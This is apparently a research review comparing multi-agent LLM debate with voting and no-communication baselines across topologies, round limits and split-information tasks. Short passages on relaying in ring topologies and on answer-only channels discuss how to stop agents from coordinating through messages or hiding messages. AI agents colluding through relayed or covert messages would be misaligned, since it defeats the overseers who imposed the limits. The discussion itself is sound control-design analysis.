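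Once more votes stop helping, agents that don't communicate have no use for extra budget, so even a small benefit from messages could put debate ahead. This happens early. Nguyen and colleagues measured error correlations between samples from one model that ranged from about 0.34 to 0.80, so an unlimited number of votes would count as only 1.3 to 2.9 independent ones. Debate's wins in the experiments by Wunderlich and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues came at budgets of up to about 20 answers, where voting had little left to gain.

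But saturation alone isn't sufficient. Ferreira and colleagues also compared larger debates with votes over 15 and 21 answers. Debate and voting differed by an average of 0.06 points across all three budgets.

**Model size and strength.** Wunderlich and colleagues used a larger model than most of the other studies did, and larger models may be better at judging a peer's argument. As a rough check, I compared debate with voting using the per-model scores published by Ferreira and colleagues. Debate leads by an average of 0.3 points over the four main tasks among the seven models with at least 26 billion parameters, and trails by 0.7 among the sixteen smaller ones. This fits the explanation, as does the small lead for debate in teams of strong models. But without two models from the Qwen3.5 family, debate trails by 0.3 points among the larger models too.

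Model size alone can't explain which models gain from interaction. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing, while the slightly larger and newer Qwen3-4B gained consistently under the same protocol. A model's training may matter more than its size.

Most of the disagreement is over gaps of one to three points, and several experiments are too small to measure such gaps reliably. Results that favour voting or show a tie cover far more models and settings than those that favour debate, so they deserve more weight as evidence of what usually happens. They don't rule out a real gain from debate for particular models and tasks. On short questions that every agent can see, a designer could reasonably expect a ban on messages to lower scores by between zero and about three points, and should test the intended model if three points would matter.

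### Small and older models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, older models, or both. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024. The newer models, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, are small versions that run on modest hardware. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, is the most capable model in these experiments, but Tran and Kiela did not compare its debates with a majority vote.

Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because a frontier model already answers nearly all the questions on common benchmarks, which leaves debate little to improve. That is a good reason not to test frontier models on school maths, but it doesn't show that debate between them would also tie with voting on problems that are still hard for them. Better models might recognise a correct minority answer more often, which would favour debate. But all copies of a model might also share the remaining errors and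 be unable to detect them, in which case neither messages nor extra votes would help much.

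## Sparse, full and no communication compared

In most of the debates described so far, every agent reads every other. A designer can also vary the number of links, so that each of ten agents reads nine peers, four, two or none. If accuracy holds until the last links are cut, limiting communication does little harm but banning it lowers accuracy substantially. If accuracy is the same at every level, including zero, the messages weren't helping and even a complete ban does no harm.

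### The claim that sparse debate is free

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared debates in which each of six agents read the responses of five, four, three or two peers. With GPT-3.5, going from five peers to two raised accuracy from 64% to 66% on algebra problems from the MATH benchmark and left it at 84.5% on school maths (GSM8K). It also cut input tokens by 41.5% on the algebra problems and 43.6% on GSM8K. Five further tests covered maths questions with images (MathVista) and predictions of which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

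| Peers each agent reads | MATH | GSM8K | MathVista | Mean of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (full) | 64.0% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 57.8% | 66.1% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 55.4% | 64.9% |
| 2 (ring) | 66.0% | 84.5% | 59.4% | 66.5% |
| Self-consistency | 60.0% | 80.0% | 53.0% | 62.8% |

The mean rises, falls and rises again as links are removed, which looks more like chance than an effect of sparsity. Each test with a GPT model used only 100 questions, so the ring's 2-point gain on MATH amounts to two questions. Li and colleagues reduced the noise by starting every topology from the same first-round answers, but the results still depend on which questions they happened to draw.

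These results suggest that reading five peers has no clear advantage over reading two. They provide little evidence about whether the two remaining messages matter. Self-consistency scored 2.8 points below full debate on average, but Li and colleagues did not match its token budget to the debate's.

### Why fewer messages might do no harm

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why a ring can keep up with full debate. The first is that wrong messages mislead agents. They showed an agent between two and five solutions to a school maths question, varied the share that was correct, and sampled its answer 100 times. Seeing more solutions helped when most were right, but made the agent much less likely to answer correctly when most were wrong. They tested only three questions, but the results suggest that a ring protects agents from wrong solutions on hard questions and gives them less help on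 easy ones.

The second reason is that a debate is effectively over once all the agents agree, because hardly any of them change their answers after that. Agents in a sparse debate take longer to agree, so they have more rounds in which to correct each other.

Delay is useful only if the later changes tend to be corrections. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, measured this in full debates among three Qwen3-8B agents. On school maths, an agent with the only right answer switched to the wrong majority answer 43.3% of the time, while an agent with the only wrong answer switched to the correct majority answer 65.2% of the time. The second rate was also higher on three other question sets. Agents were therefore more easily persuaded of right answers than wrong ones, but they still gave up many right ones. A fixed ring removes helpful and harmful messages alike, so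 there is no general reason for it to beat full debate.

### From nine peers to none

Bertalanič and Fortuna extended the comparison to include no communication. They used ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which answered each question and then revised their answers twice. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers five difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. With reduced communication, each agent read responses from two or four randomly chosen peers each round. With no communication, each agent corrected its own answers in isolation.

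| Peers each agent reads | GSM-Hard | Total tokens | MMLU-Hard | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (full) | 58.8% | 18,240 | 60.7% | 17,401 |
| 4 | 56.7% | 11,134 | 59.7% | 10,316 |
| 2 | 59.7% | 8,251 | 60.7% | 7,854 |
| 0 | 61.0% | 5,396 | 66.7% | 6,170 |

Reducing the number of peers from nine to two reproduced the earlier finding that accuracy stays about the same while using less than half the tokens. But going from two peers to none raised accuracy, by 1.3 points on GSM-Hard and 6.0 points on MMLU-Hard.

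The silent team used fewer tokens in total than full debate on MMLU-Hard, where an equal budget would have allowed it about 28 agents instead of ten. It still scored higher, so matching the budgets would probably not have changed the ranking. The two generated similar numbers of tokens, 2,779 for the silent team and 2,312 for full debate.

The 6-point lead depends on the sampling temperature. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, self-correction fell to 60.0% on MMLU-Hard, while full debate scored 61.7%. This was the only setting in which debate scored higher, and the difference was not significant. On GSM-Hard, self-correction still led by 1.4 points.

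#### How much agents conform

Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that conformity is already high when agents read only two peers. With two peers, agents adopted the most common peer answer 69.4% of the time on GSM-Hard and 77.2% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 73.4% and 85.5% with nine.

These rates probably overstate how much agents copied, because agents running the same model often agree without exchanging messages. In the silent teams, an average of 73.0% of agents on GSM-Hard and 81.0% on MMLU-Hard gave the team's most common answer. When agents read two peers, the shares were 78.4% and 81.6%, so agreement hardly rose on MMLU-Hard. With nine peers, they were 83.5% and 90.1%.

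Sparse links preserved more variety, as Li and colleagues argued. At least one agent had the right answer on 83.0% of MMLU-Hard questions when each agent had two peers, compared with 74.3% when each had nine. The extra variety didn't improve the team's vote, which scored 60.7% in both cases.

### Relevant messages, irrelevant text and silence

Bertalanič and Fortuna also compared full debate to no communication on two other models, and added their noise control, in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems.

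| Model and task | Full debate | Noise control | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the paper's summary gives 2.1 as the low end). It also scored below the better of the two controls, and the difference was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral but not for Llama.

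The noise control, in which agents read irrelevant reasoning, helps to explain the losses. On GSM-Hard, Ministral lost 27.6 points when its agents read their peers' messages and 17.0 when they read irrelevant reasoning, so most of the loss may come from extra text in the prompt, whatever it contains. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, irrelevant text accounts for only 1.7 of the 6.0 points lost, and the other 4.3 seem to come from the content of the messages. Only Llama on MMLU-Hard did better with relevant messages than with irrelevant ones, by 1.3 points.

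A low output limit can make messages look more harmful than they are. Bertalanič and Fortuna first ran MMLU-Hard with a limit of 350 tokens per answer. Ministral's debaters wrote longer answers after reading their peers, and 82.2% of their final answers were cut off before the part the scoring program needed. Debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points at this limit, but by only 3.3 points at 1,024 tokens. Cut-off answers can't explain Ministral's large loss on GSM-Hard, where fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable.

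A larger model did not reverse the result. In a preliminary test of Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, debate scored 58.6%, the noise control 59.0% and self-correction 63.0%.

#### Correct answers lost in the vote

Bertalanič and Fortuna also counted the questions on which at least one agent was right but the team's vote was wrong. They attribute this loss mainly to conformity, but in their MMLU-Hard results, teams that did not communicate lost more correct answers this way.

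| Model | At least one agent right, debate | Lost in the vote, debate | At least one agent right, silent | Lost in the vote, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 13.7 points | 87.7% | 21.0 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81.0% | 19.0 points | 88.0% | 22.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 24.3 points | 89.3% | 41.7 points |

Debating agents abandon many correct answers before the vote. Agents that don't communicate keep theirs, though some of those answers will be lucky guesses among four options. A better aggregator would have more correct answers to choose from in a team that doesn't communicate, so majority voting may understate what such a team can do.

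Ministral's results on GSM-Hard show the most damage from debate. In 100 cases, its silent team solved a problem and its debaters did not. In 96 of these, at least one debater had been right before reading any messages, and in 56 a majority had been.

### What a missing silent arm hides

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests on GSM-Hard, a single answer from Qwen scored 25.6%. Revision and voting alone, with no messages between agents, raised accuracy to 61.0%. Debate in which each agent read two peers scored 59.7%, and reading seven more peers added nothing. If the runs without messages had been left out, a reader could conclude that a few messages supply nearly all the benefit of communication.

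Sparse and full debate can score the same in at least three situations. In these invented examples, all systems have the same budget.

| Situation | Silent | Sparse | Full | Tax for a sparse limit | Tax for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few messages are enough | 70% | 78% | 78% | 0 | 8 points |
| Messages make no difference | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0 | 0 |
| Messages do harm | 82% | 78% | 78% | 0 | 0 |

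A researcher who tests only sparse and full debate gets 78% for both in all of these situations, and so can't tell them apart. A designer can use those results to decide whether a sparse limit lowers performance, but not whether to ban messages, because a ban lowers accuracy by 8 points in the first situation and doesn't lower it in the others. In the third situation, a ban would be cheaper than sparse debate and more accurate.

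When agents that don't communicate outperform those that do while using fewer tokens, as happened in most of Bertalanič and Fortuna's comparisons, the result is still informative even though compute was unequal. But if they do worse with fewer tokens, they may only have needed more attempts.

### Fixed, random and chosen links

Experiments that compare sparse graphs disagree about whether it matters which peers an agent reads. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debate for fourteen rounds, each reading two peers per round. A fixed ring averaged 76.3% over five benchmarks, newly drawn random peers 76.9%, and links learned on separate questions 76.3%. All three used about 57,000 tokens per question. The average scores on each benchmark mostly move in steps of two-thirds of a point, which suggests only about 150 scored answers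 per benchmark, too few for differences this small to mean much. The experiment did not test agents that read no peers or agents that read all of them, so it shows that these ways of choosing two peers are about equally good, but not whether reading any peers helps.

Fixed sparse graphs lost accuracy in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026). The six agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and answered 300 questions from each of three benchmarks.

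| System | School maths | Logic | Commonsense | Tokens on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent votes | 78.5% | 72.4% | 80.2% | 2,500 |
| Ring | 80.1% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 4,200 |
| Random, two peers | 80.5% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 4,200 |
| Full debate | 82.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 14,800 |

The ring scores 1.5 to 2.5 points below full debate, and no communication scores 1.6 to 1.9 points below the ring. Token use rises along with accuracy, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of communication. On school maths, the tokens used by full debate would have given the no-communication condition about 35 votes instead of six. The ring also used less than a third of full debate's tokens, so its 2-point loss doesn't measure the effect of limiting communication at equal compute.

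Gou and Liu propose a system in which each agent reads the two peers that look most useful, judged partly by their past reliability, confidence and disagreement with that agent. It beat full debate by about 2 points while using about 30% as many tokens. But the system also gives trusted agents more weight in the final vote and can use a verifier to decide which agents to trust, so its lead may come from better selection among answers instead of better choices of which peers each agent reads.

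Wu and colleagues found a much larger gap between fixed and chosen links. In debates among six agents running on three different models, a ring averaged 52.7% over three benchmarks and a star 58.0%. A controller they trained to pick each agent's peers reached 70.0% with fewer tokens. They didn't test agents with no communication or with full communication, so we can't tell whether the fixed graphs lost accuracy relative to either. The ring may well have been less accurate than no communication. It scored 70% on school maths, whereas a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models, scored 81.3% when Hu and colleagues tested it with different prompts.

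The choice of which agents to link may matter more when they differ in ability. Copies of one model are nearly interchangeable, so a random peer is about as useful as a chosen one. Li and colleagues tested a star with one GPT-3.5 agent and five weaker Mistral 7B agents on predicting which reply people would find less harmful. Accuracy was 67.0% with the stronger model at the centre and 65.8% with it at the edge. A designer who must cut links in a mixed team should probably keep those that let the other agents read the strongest agent's output.

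#### A silent arm at equal tokens

Wu and colleagues' main experiments included systems whose agents did not communicate, and one of these used about as many tokens as the controlled debate. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini over four maths benchmarks and four sets of knowledge questions.

| System | Maths | Tokens | Knowledge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes | 55.5% | 2,000 | 68.9% | 1,700 |
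| Sixteen votes | 59.7% | 11,100 | 70.3% | 9,300 |
| Full debate, three agents | 56.9% | 22,200 | 69.6% | 19,500 |
| Debate with trained controller | 65.1% | 11,100 | 75.0% | 8,400 |

Full debate scored below the sixteen-vote baseline and used about twice the tokens. The controlled debate beat that baseline by 5.4 and 4.7 points with roughly equal token use, which is among the better evidence that messages can help on shared questions. A researcher who compared only full debate with no communication would have missed this gain and concluded that banning messages does not reduce performance.

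But the controller had advantages that the voters lacked. Wu and colleagues trained it on questions with known answers, and it also adjusted each agent's sampling temperature during the debate. A fairer baseline without communication would have a trained controller to set its temperatures and weight its votes. Wu and colleagues also tested a version with every link cut and the temperature control still active, and it performed worse than the complete system. The links therefore seem to contribute something, but Wu and colleagues didn't match the two versions on tokens, so it's unclear how much.

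### Limits on rounds and message length

A designer can also keep every link and limit how often agents exchange messages or how long the messages are. Cutting rounds reduces how much agents write as well as how much they read.

Stopping early seems to be the limit that reduces accuracy least. When Wang, Li and colleagues stopped their random-peer debates after round 3 instead of round 14, tokens per question fell by 78%, from 57,400 to 12,400, and accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 76.9% at round 14. They repeated the comparison with three other models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest, scored higher at round 3 on all three benchmarks, including 58.7% against 54.7% on very difficult science questions. But the result doesn't hold for every model and task, since GPT-4.1 lost 4.7 points on school maths by stopping early.

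Most of these savings come from removing rounds that few designers would run. Within the first few rounds, it is less clear how much stopping early lowers the score. On Gou and Liu's logic questions, full debate scored 72.4% before any messages, then 74.5%, 76.1% and 76.8% after one, two and three exchanges. The first exchange produced about half of the total gain, whereas in the mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues tested, it produced nearly all of the gain.

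Gou and Liu also varied each kind of limit separately in their own system, which normally lets each agent read messages from two peers over at most three rounds. The system averaged 82.7% across the three benchmarks.

| Change | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 82.7% | 4,430 |
| One peer instead of two | 81.4% | 3,210 |
| Three peers instead of two | 83.0% | 5,860 |
| Two rounds instead of three | 82.0% | 3,720 |
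| Four rounds instead of three | 82.8% | 5,180 |

Message length affected accuracy least. Agents normally sent at most 120 words, containing their answer, one key reason and one possible objection. Removing this compression raised accuracy on school maths from 84.3% to 84.5% and increased token use by 82%. None of these variations removes messages altogether, so they show that extra communication adds little but don't measure the benefit over no communication.

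Limits on links and rounds reinforce each other. In a ring of eight agents, each exchange carries information one step further. After two exchanges, an agent has heard directly or indirectly from four of the other seven agents, and after four, it has heard from all seven. This seems to matter little on shared questions, because every agent starts with the whole problem.

Message relaying matters more for safety. In a ring that runs for many rounds, any two agents can communicate because their neighbours can pass messages on. To stop two agents from coordinating through messages, a designer has to cut every path between them or end the debate before a message could arrive. A cap on message length reduces how much they can send each other, but even a short message may be enough to agree on a plan.

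## Tasks in which each agent holds different information

In the debates compared so far, every agent saw the whole question and could work out an answer alone. Those results don't apply to tasks in which each agent has only some of the facts, because agents that vote without communicating can't get the facts they lack, however many of them vote.

Suppose two agents each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and must say whether the sum of the two is odd. Whichever bit an agent sees, the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent is right 50% of the time. A vote between the two agents, with ties settled by a coin flip, is also right 50% of the time. If one agent can send its bit to the other, accuracy rises to 100%. Banning messages therefore lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points, however much compute the agents use.

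With more agents, an agent that knows all the bits but one still answers correctly only 50% of the time. In a ring of eight agents, two exchanges therefore don't improve accuracy, because each agent is still missing some bits, but four exchanges solve the problem. A cap on rounds that doesn't reduce accuracy when agents share the same information can thus reduce it to chance when the information is split among them. On most real tasks, though, an agent missing a few facts can usually still make a good guess.

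The final vote can also carry information. If three agents agree beforehand to vote "even" when they hold a 1 and "odd" when they hold a 0, the majority is right 75% of the time. A program that counts the "even" votes would get the exact sum. A researcher who bans messages must therefore specify what the aggregator may do with the agents' outputs.

### The minimum that agents must exchange

Andrew Yao founded the study of communication complexity in 1979. The communication complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits that parties with separate inputs must exchange to be sure of solving it, no matter how much each one computes. If only one of two agents has to answer, the odd-or-even problem needs one bit of communication, even if each agent held a million bits, because the other agent can add up its own bits and report whether the total is odd.

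Limiting which agents may speak can matter as much as limiting how much they may say. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses a lookup problem in which one agent holds a table of K yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry is needed. If only the table holder may speak, it has to send all K bits to be certain of including the right one. If the other agent may ask first, the question takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the answer takes one. For a table of 1,024 entries, the total is 11 bits instead of 1,024.

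Better agents can't remove the loss caused by a cap below this minimum. A cap above the minimum may still lower performance, because agents write in words and don't have the most compact code.

### A floor, a ceiling and the share between them

Split tasks need two baselines. The floor, F, is the score of a silent team whose members each have only their own facts. The ceiling, C, is the score of a pooled-information agent, a single agent that has all the facts and the same budget as the team. If a team under a communication limit scores T, the share of the gap it recovers is

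(T − F) / (C − F).

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured all three scores, though not at equal budgets. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks in which the shared facts favour a wrong option, and private facts together identify the right one. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that one destination has a bridge and well-stocked hotels, but only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

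| Team | Silent | After discussion | With all facts | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |

GPT-4.1's floor is far below chance because the shared facts mislead every agent toward the same wrong answer, so extra silent votes would only reinforce the error. The ceiling in these experiments is the accuracy of a single answer, whereas the teams discussed each task over many rounds. A pooled agent with the team's budget could have voted over several answers and would probably have scored higher, which would lower the shares.

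An unrestricted team can forward all its facts to one member if the task allows it and the facts fit in one context. The pooled agent is then close to a design that an unrestricted designer could choose, so C − T estimates the capability tax, apart from the compute used for forwarding.

The pooled agent should receive the facts in the same form as the team does. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, split a maze between two agents by hiding half the cells of each agent's map. For a fair comparison, they propose giving a single agent both partial maps instead of one complete map, so that it also has to combine them.

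#### A ceiling that teams can exceed

The score of agents given all the facts is not a true upper bound, because they may overlook some of them. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a controller that tracks agents' stated beliefs, chooses who speaks next, and asks that agent for new evidence, a clarification or a challenge. They tested it on HiddenBench with twelve models. On average, silent agents scored 9%, agents speaking in a fixed order scored 27%, and silent agents with all the evidence scored 70%. Teams with the best controller scored 83%, recovering about 120% of the gap between silent agents without all the evidence and those with it.

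This comparison favours the controlled teams, because the controller tries out every permitted action before it commits to a message, which takes much more compute than having agents answer once. The controlled teams' scores are also all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they answered about 45 tasks instead of all 65. But a share above 100% still shows that the ceiling was too low. On a set of travel-planning tasks, even agents that spoke in a fixed order scored 49.8%, against 36.6% for silent agents with all the evidence. A researcher with such a result should give the pooled agent more attempts, or have it go through the evidence in steps, before concluding that splitting the evidence helps.

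### What pooling hides

Sometimes the reason for splitting the facts also rules out the pooled agent. If two hospitals may not share patient records, no permitted system can reach the score of an agent that sees both sets. The gap between the pooled agent and a limited team then includes losses from both the privacy rule and the communication limit. To isolate the effect of the limit, a researcher should compare the limited team with the best team that obeys the same privacy rule but can otherwise communicate freely. The pooled score still helps estimate how much the privacy rule itself lowers performance. The same applies when a designer separates agents for safety so that none of them sees everything.

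When the information is divided because of context length, the pooled agent may be unable to read all of it, or may read it badly. Its score then understates how well an agent could do with all the facts, and a poor team can look good by comparison. Researchers can avoid this by testing smaller problems that fit in one context, but those problems don't need a team. Agents' observations can also be hard to combine for other reasons. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents with different kinds of sensor, which may not be able to interpret one another's raw data.

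### Calculations spread over up to 100 agents

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, split the data for 30 calculations equally among 2 to 100 agents. They sorted the tasks by how much communication an efficient solution requires:

- Level I tasks, such as finding the largest number, need one partial result from each agent.
- Level II tasks, such as running totals, need exchanges between neighbours.
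- Level III tasks, such as sorting, may need data to pass between any two agents.

Depending on the run, the agents could send addressed messages, broadcast or use shared files, for up to 100 rounds. The success rate is the share of agents that submitted the right answer. Averaged over all settings, it was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

Liu and colleagues also gave a single agent all the data. The table compares it with teams on the same amount of data.

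| Agents sharing the data | Level I, single agent | Level I, team | Level III, single agent | Level III, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The exact gaps are uncertain because the paper may have mislabeled some or all of these scores. It attributes them to GPT-OSS-120B, but the team scores average about 62%, which is close to DeepSeek's 61.2% and far above the 34.4% average reported elsewhere in the paper for GPT-OSS-120B's two-agent teams. If the single-agent scores do belong to GPT-OSS-120B, the gap for its teams is much larger than the table shows.

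The ceiling falls steeply as the data grow, though the context window does not limit it. An average agent's share was 312 tokens, so the data for 100 agents would total about 31,000 tokens, a quarter of the 128,000-token window. The agents had no calculator or code tools, and long calculations in text are prone to error.

Liu and colleagues express the loss as 1 − T/C, which assumes that a team that cannot communicate would score zero. They did not test such a team, and on some tasks it would score well above zero. For example, if two agents each submit the largest number in their own half of the data, one of them is always right, so the floor is 50%. A team that scored 82% (T) against a ceiling of 96.7% (C) would then have recovered 69% of the gap between floor and ceiling, whereas T/C gives 85%.

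#### Few messages needed, but few successes

Two of the Level I tasks show that communication complexity alone predicts little about success. Finding the largest number and computing a checksum both need one short number from each agent, yet teams of DeepSeek agents succeeded 93.3% of the time on the maximum and 6.1% on the checksum. The checksum extends the odd-or-even problem to longer numbers, so leaving out one agent's data usually makes the answer wrong, whereas it seldom changes the maximum.

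In one checksum run, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In another, 86 of 100 agents agreed on a number and the rest submitted eleven other numbers. Agents submitted too early in 37.2% of the runs that Liu and colleagues classified, disagreed in 29.9%, and miscalculated despite having all the data in 28.6%. Some runs fell into more than one category. A larger message allowance would not have directly prevented any of these failures, because the channel was already open.

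### Sending conclusions or facts

Some communication limits restrict what messages may contain. A designer worried about hidden messages might let agents exchange only proposed answers or probabilities, which leave less room to hide a message than free text does. On split tasks, such a limit can reduce performance as much as preventing the agents from communicating at all.

Chu and Shen illustrate this with two agents, one that knows which type of connector a customer ordered and one that knows which type was delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it sees. The agents therefore learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, but they can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging the types.

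They define the loss from this restriction as

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U),

where Y is the answer, S the shared information, P the agents' exact probabilities, U their private facts, and H the uncertainty that remains about Y. In the connector example, Δ is one bit, all the uncertainty there was. In nine versions of a related task, the loss that they measured with Qwen3.5-27B was always within 0.03 bits of Δ. A designer who can model a task this precisely can predict the cost of the restriction before running any agents.

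Agents need to share only their probabilities when their private observations are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. For example, if a fault is as likely as not beforehand and three sensors that are each right 70% of the time all indicate one, the combined probability of a fault is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%. A program can calculate this from the three reports of 70%. If the sensors share evidence, the program must also count that evidence only once. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B recovered the exact combined probability this way in all 32 cases. But on 60 orders that specified a connector, a capacity and a temperature, combining probabilities gave 44 right answers, while forwarding the specifications gave 60.

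#### A budget on delivered tokens

Chu and Shen also ran the lookup problem with a limit of 64 tokens on delivered messages. The answer was right in 74 of 100 cases when a program sent as many table entries as would fit, and in all 100 when the other agent could ask first. A more compact code removed the advantage of asking first. It fitted whole tables of up to 64 entries within the limit, and both methods answered all 50 sampled cases correctly.

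Here too, which method looks more efficient depends on whether the budget counts delivered messages or computation. With Qwen3.5-27B, asking first delivered 28 tokens per case, compared with 61 for sending entries. However, asking first took three calls instead of one and used 2.6 times as many tokens of computation (12,203 compared with 4,680).

#### Answers, probabilities and free text in a maze

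Shi and colleagues prove that exchanging only proposed actions can stop a conversation from making progress. In a small case of their model, Alice holds b₁ and b₃ and Bob holds b₂, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The probability that action 1 is correct is

0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1. If Alice and Bob exchange probabilities, Alice starts at 0.70 and Bob replies 0.55, from which Alice works out that b₂ is −1 and arrives at the true value, 0.45. If they exchange only actions, Alice proposes action 1 and so does Bob, since 0.55 is above one half. Bob would have proposed it with either value of b₂, so Alice learns nothing and both keep proposing action 1. Over all cases, exchanging only actions leads them to choose the worse action a quarter of the time. The two actions are almost equally good in those cases, so accuracy falls only from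 72.5% to 70%, which is what Alice would score without hearing from Bob.

They then tested language models on the split maze, with ten attempts at each of 30 mazes. The agents exchanged messages for four rounds before each move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. Asking the models for probabilities instead of actions helped only GPT-4.1-mini, and only slightly. The other three models, including GPT-5, did about as well or worse because their stated probabilities were unreliable. After a small program trained on other mazes corrected these probabilities, success at least doubled for every model.

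Some of this improvement doesn't come from better communication. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and for GPT-5.4-nano a simple rule that overrode moves up or left did about as well as the trained program. A silent agent could use the same rule, so the floor should include it. With GPT-5, the program did slightly better than the rule after several rounds.

The two models tested had success rates near zero when agents received the other agent's full response, the richest channel in the experiment. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of mazes when it saw the complete map.

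### Losses from the limit and losses from poor use

Since unrestricted text did so badly in the maze, a study that compared it with no communication would find that banning messages barely reduces performance. That would be true of those agents as they were run, but it would be weak evidence about the channel's value. How agents use a channel can make a large difference, as HiddenBench shows. Li, Naito and Shirado tested three ways of using an open channel on 18 of its tasks.

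| How agents used the channel | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Two structured exchanges | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Banning messages can lower the GPT-4.1 team's score by at most 3.7 points compared with ordinary discussion, because the score can't fall below zero. Compared with full disclosure, the ban probably lowers the score by 70 to 85 points, given that silent agents averaged between 8% and 22% on the full benchmark across fifteen models. Both comparisons use the same models and facts.

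In the structured exchanges, each agent twice shared one or two relevant facts and one reason to doubt the leading option, then summed up the evidence before voting. If a limit allowed only this much communication, GPT-4.1 would score about 13 points lower than with full disclosure, and Gemini about 26 points lower. These estimates are more useful to a designer than any from the ordinary discussions, although the arms did not use equal budgets.

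HiddenBench probably exaggerates the contrast. Li, Naito and Shirado generated most of its tasks automatically and kept only those on which GPT-4.1 scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with only one agent's share. Still, the experiment shows that a communication limit can seem harmless only because the agents were using the channel poorly. That result may not last, because a new protocol can help the same models use the channel better. Newer models may also learn to ask for the facts they lack, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did, but greater ability doesn't guarantee this. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning finished 75 points below its own score with all the facts. A designer who adopts a limit because it seems harmless should measure its effect on performance again whenever the models or the protocol change.

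The opposite mistake is to blame the agents' choice of messages for errors that the instructions may have caused. In the orders task, Chu and Shen's discussing agents got only 53 of 60 right with Qwen3.5-27B. The instructions limited the first speaker to two facts when three were relevant, and a temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the 60 conversations. When each agent had a larger allowance and chose its facts independently, the same model got all 60 right.

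Having a program choose the messages instead of the agents helps separate the loss caused by the limit from the loss caused by poor message choices. The program sends the most useful messages the limit allows, and the same model reads them and answers. If the answers are good, the limit leaves enough room and the agents were using it badly. If the answers are poor, the researcher should test the model with all the facts before attributing the errors to the limit, because the model may make mistakes even with full information. Given a full 1,024-entry table, Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens, and all 25 with up to 32,768.

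## Long tasks with tools and divided work

In most of the experiments so far, agents read a question or some facts and wrote an answer. Agents that search the web, repair software or manage bookings call a tool, read what it returns and choose the next action, often dozens of times.

A team can divide such a task. One agent might read a company's filings while another reads the news. Even if the agents started with the same information, they end up with different facts and need some way to combine them.

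Agents' actions can also change an environment they share. If two agents each refund the same customer, the customer gets the money twice, and a vote at the end can't undo it. Agents that can't send messages can still communicate through a shared environment, for example by leaving notes in a file. A communication limit therefore has to cover shared files and databases, or the designer has to give each agent its own copy.

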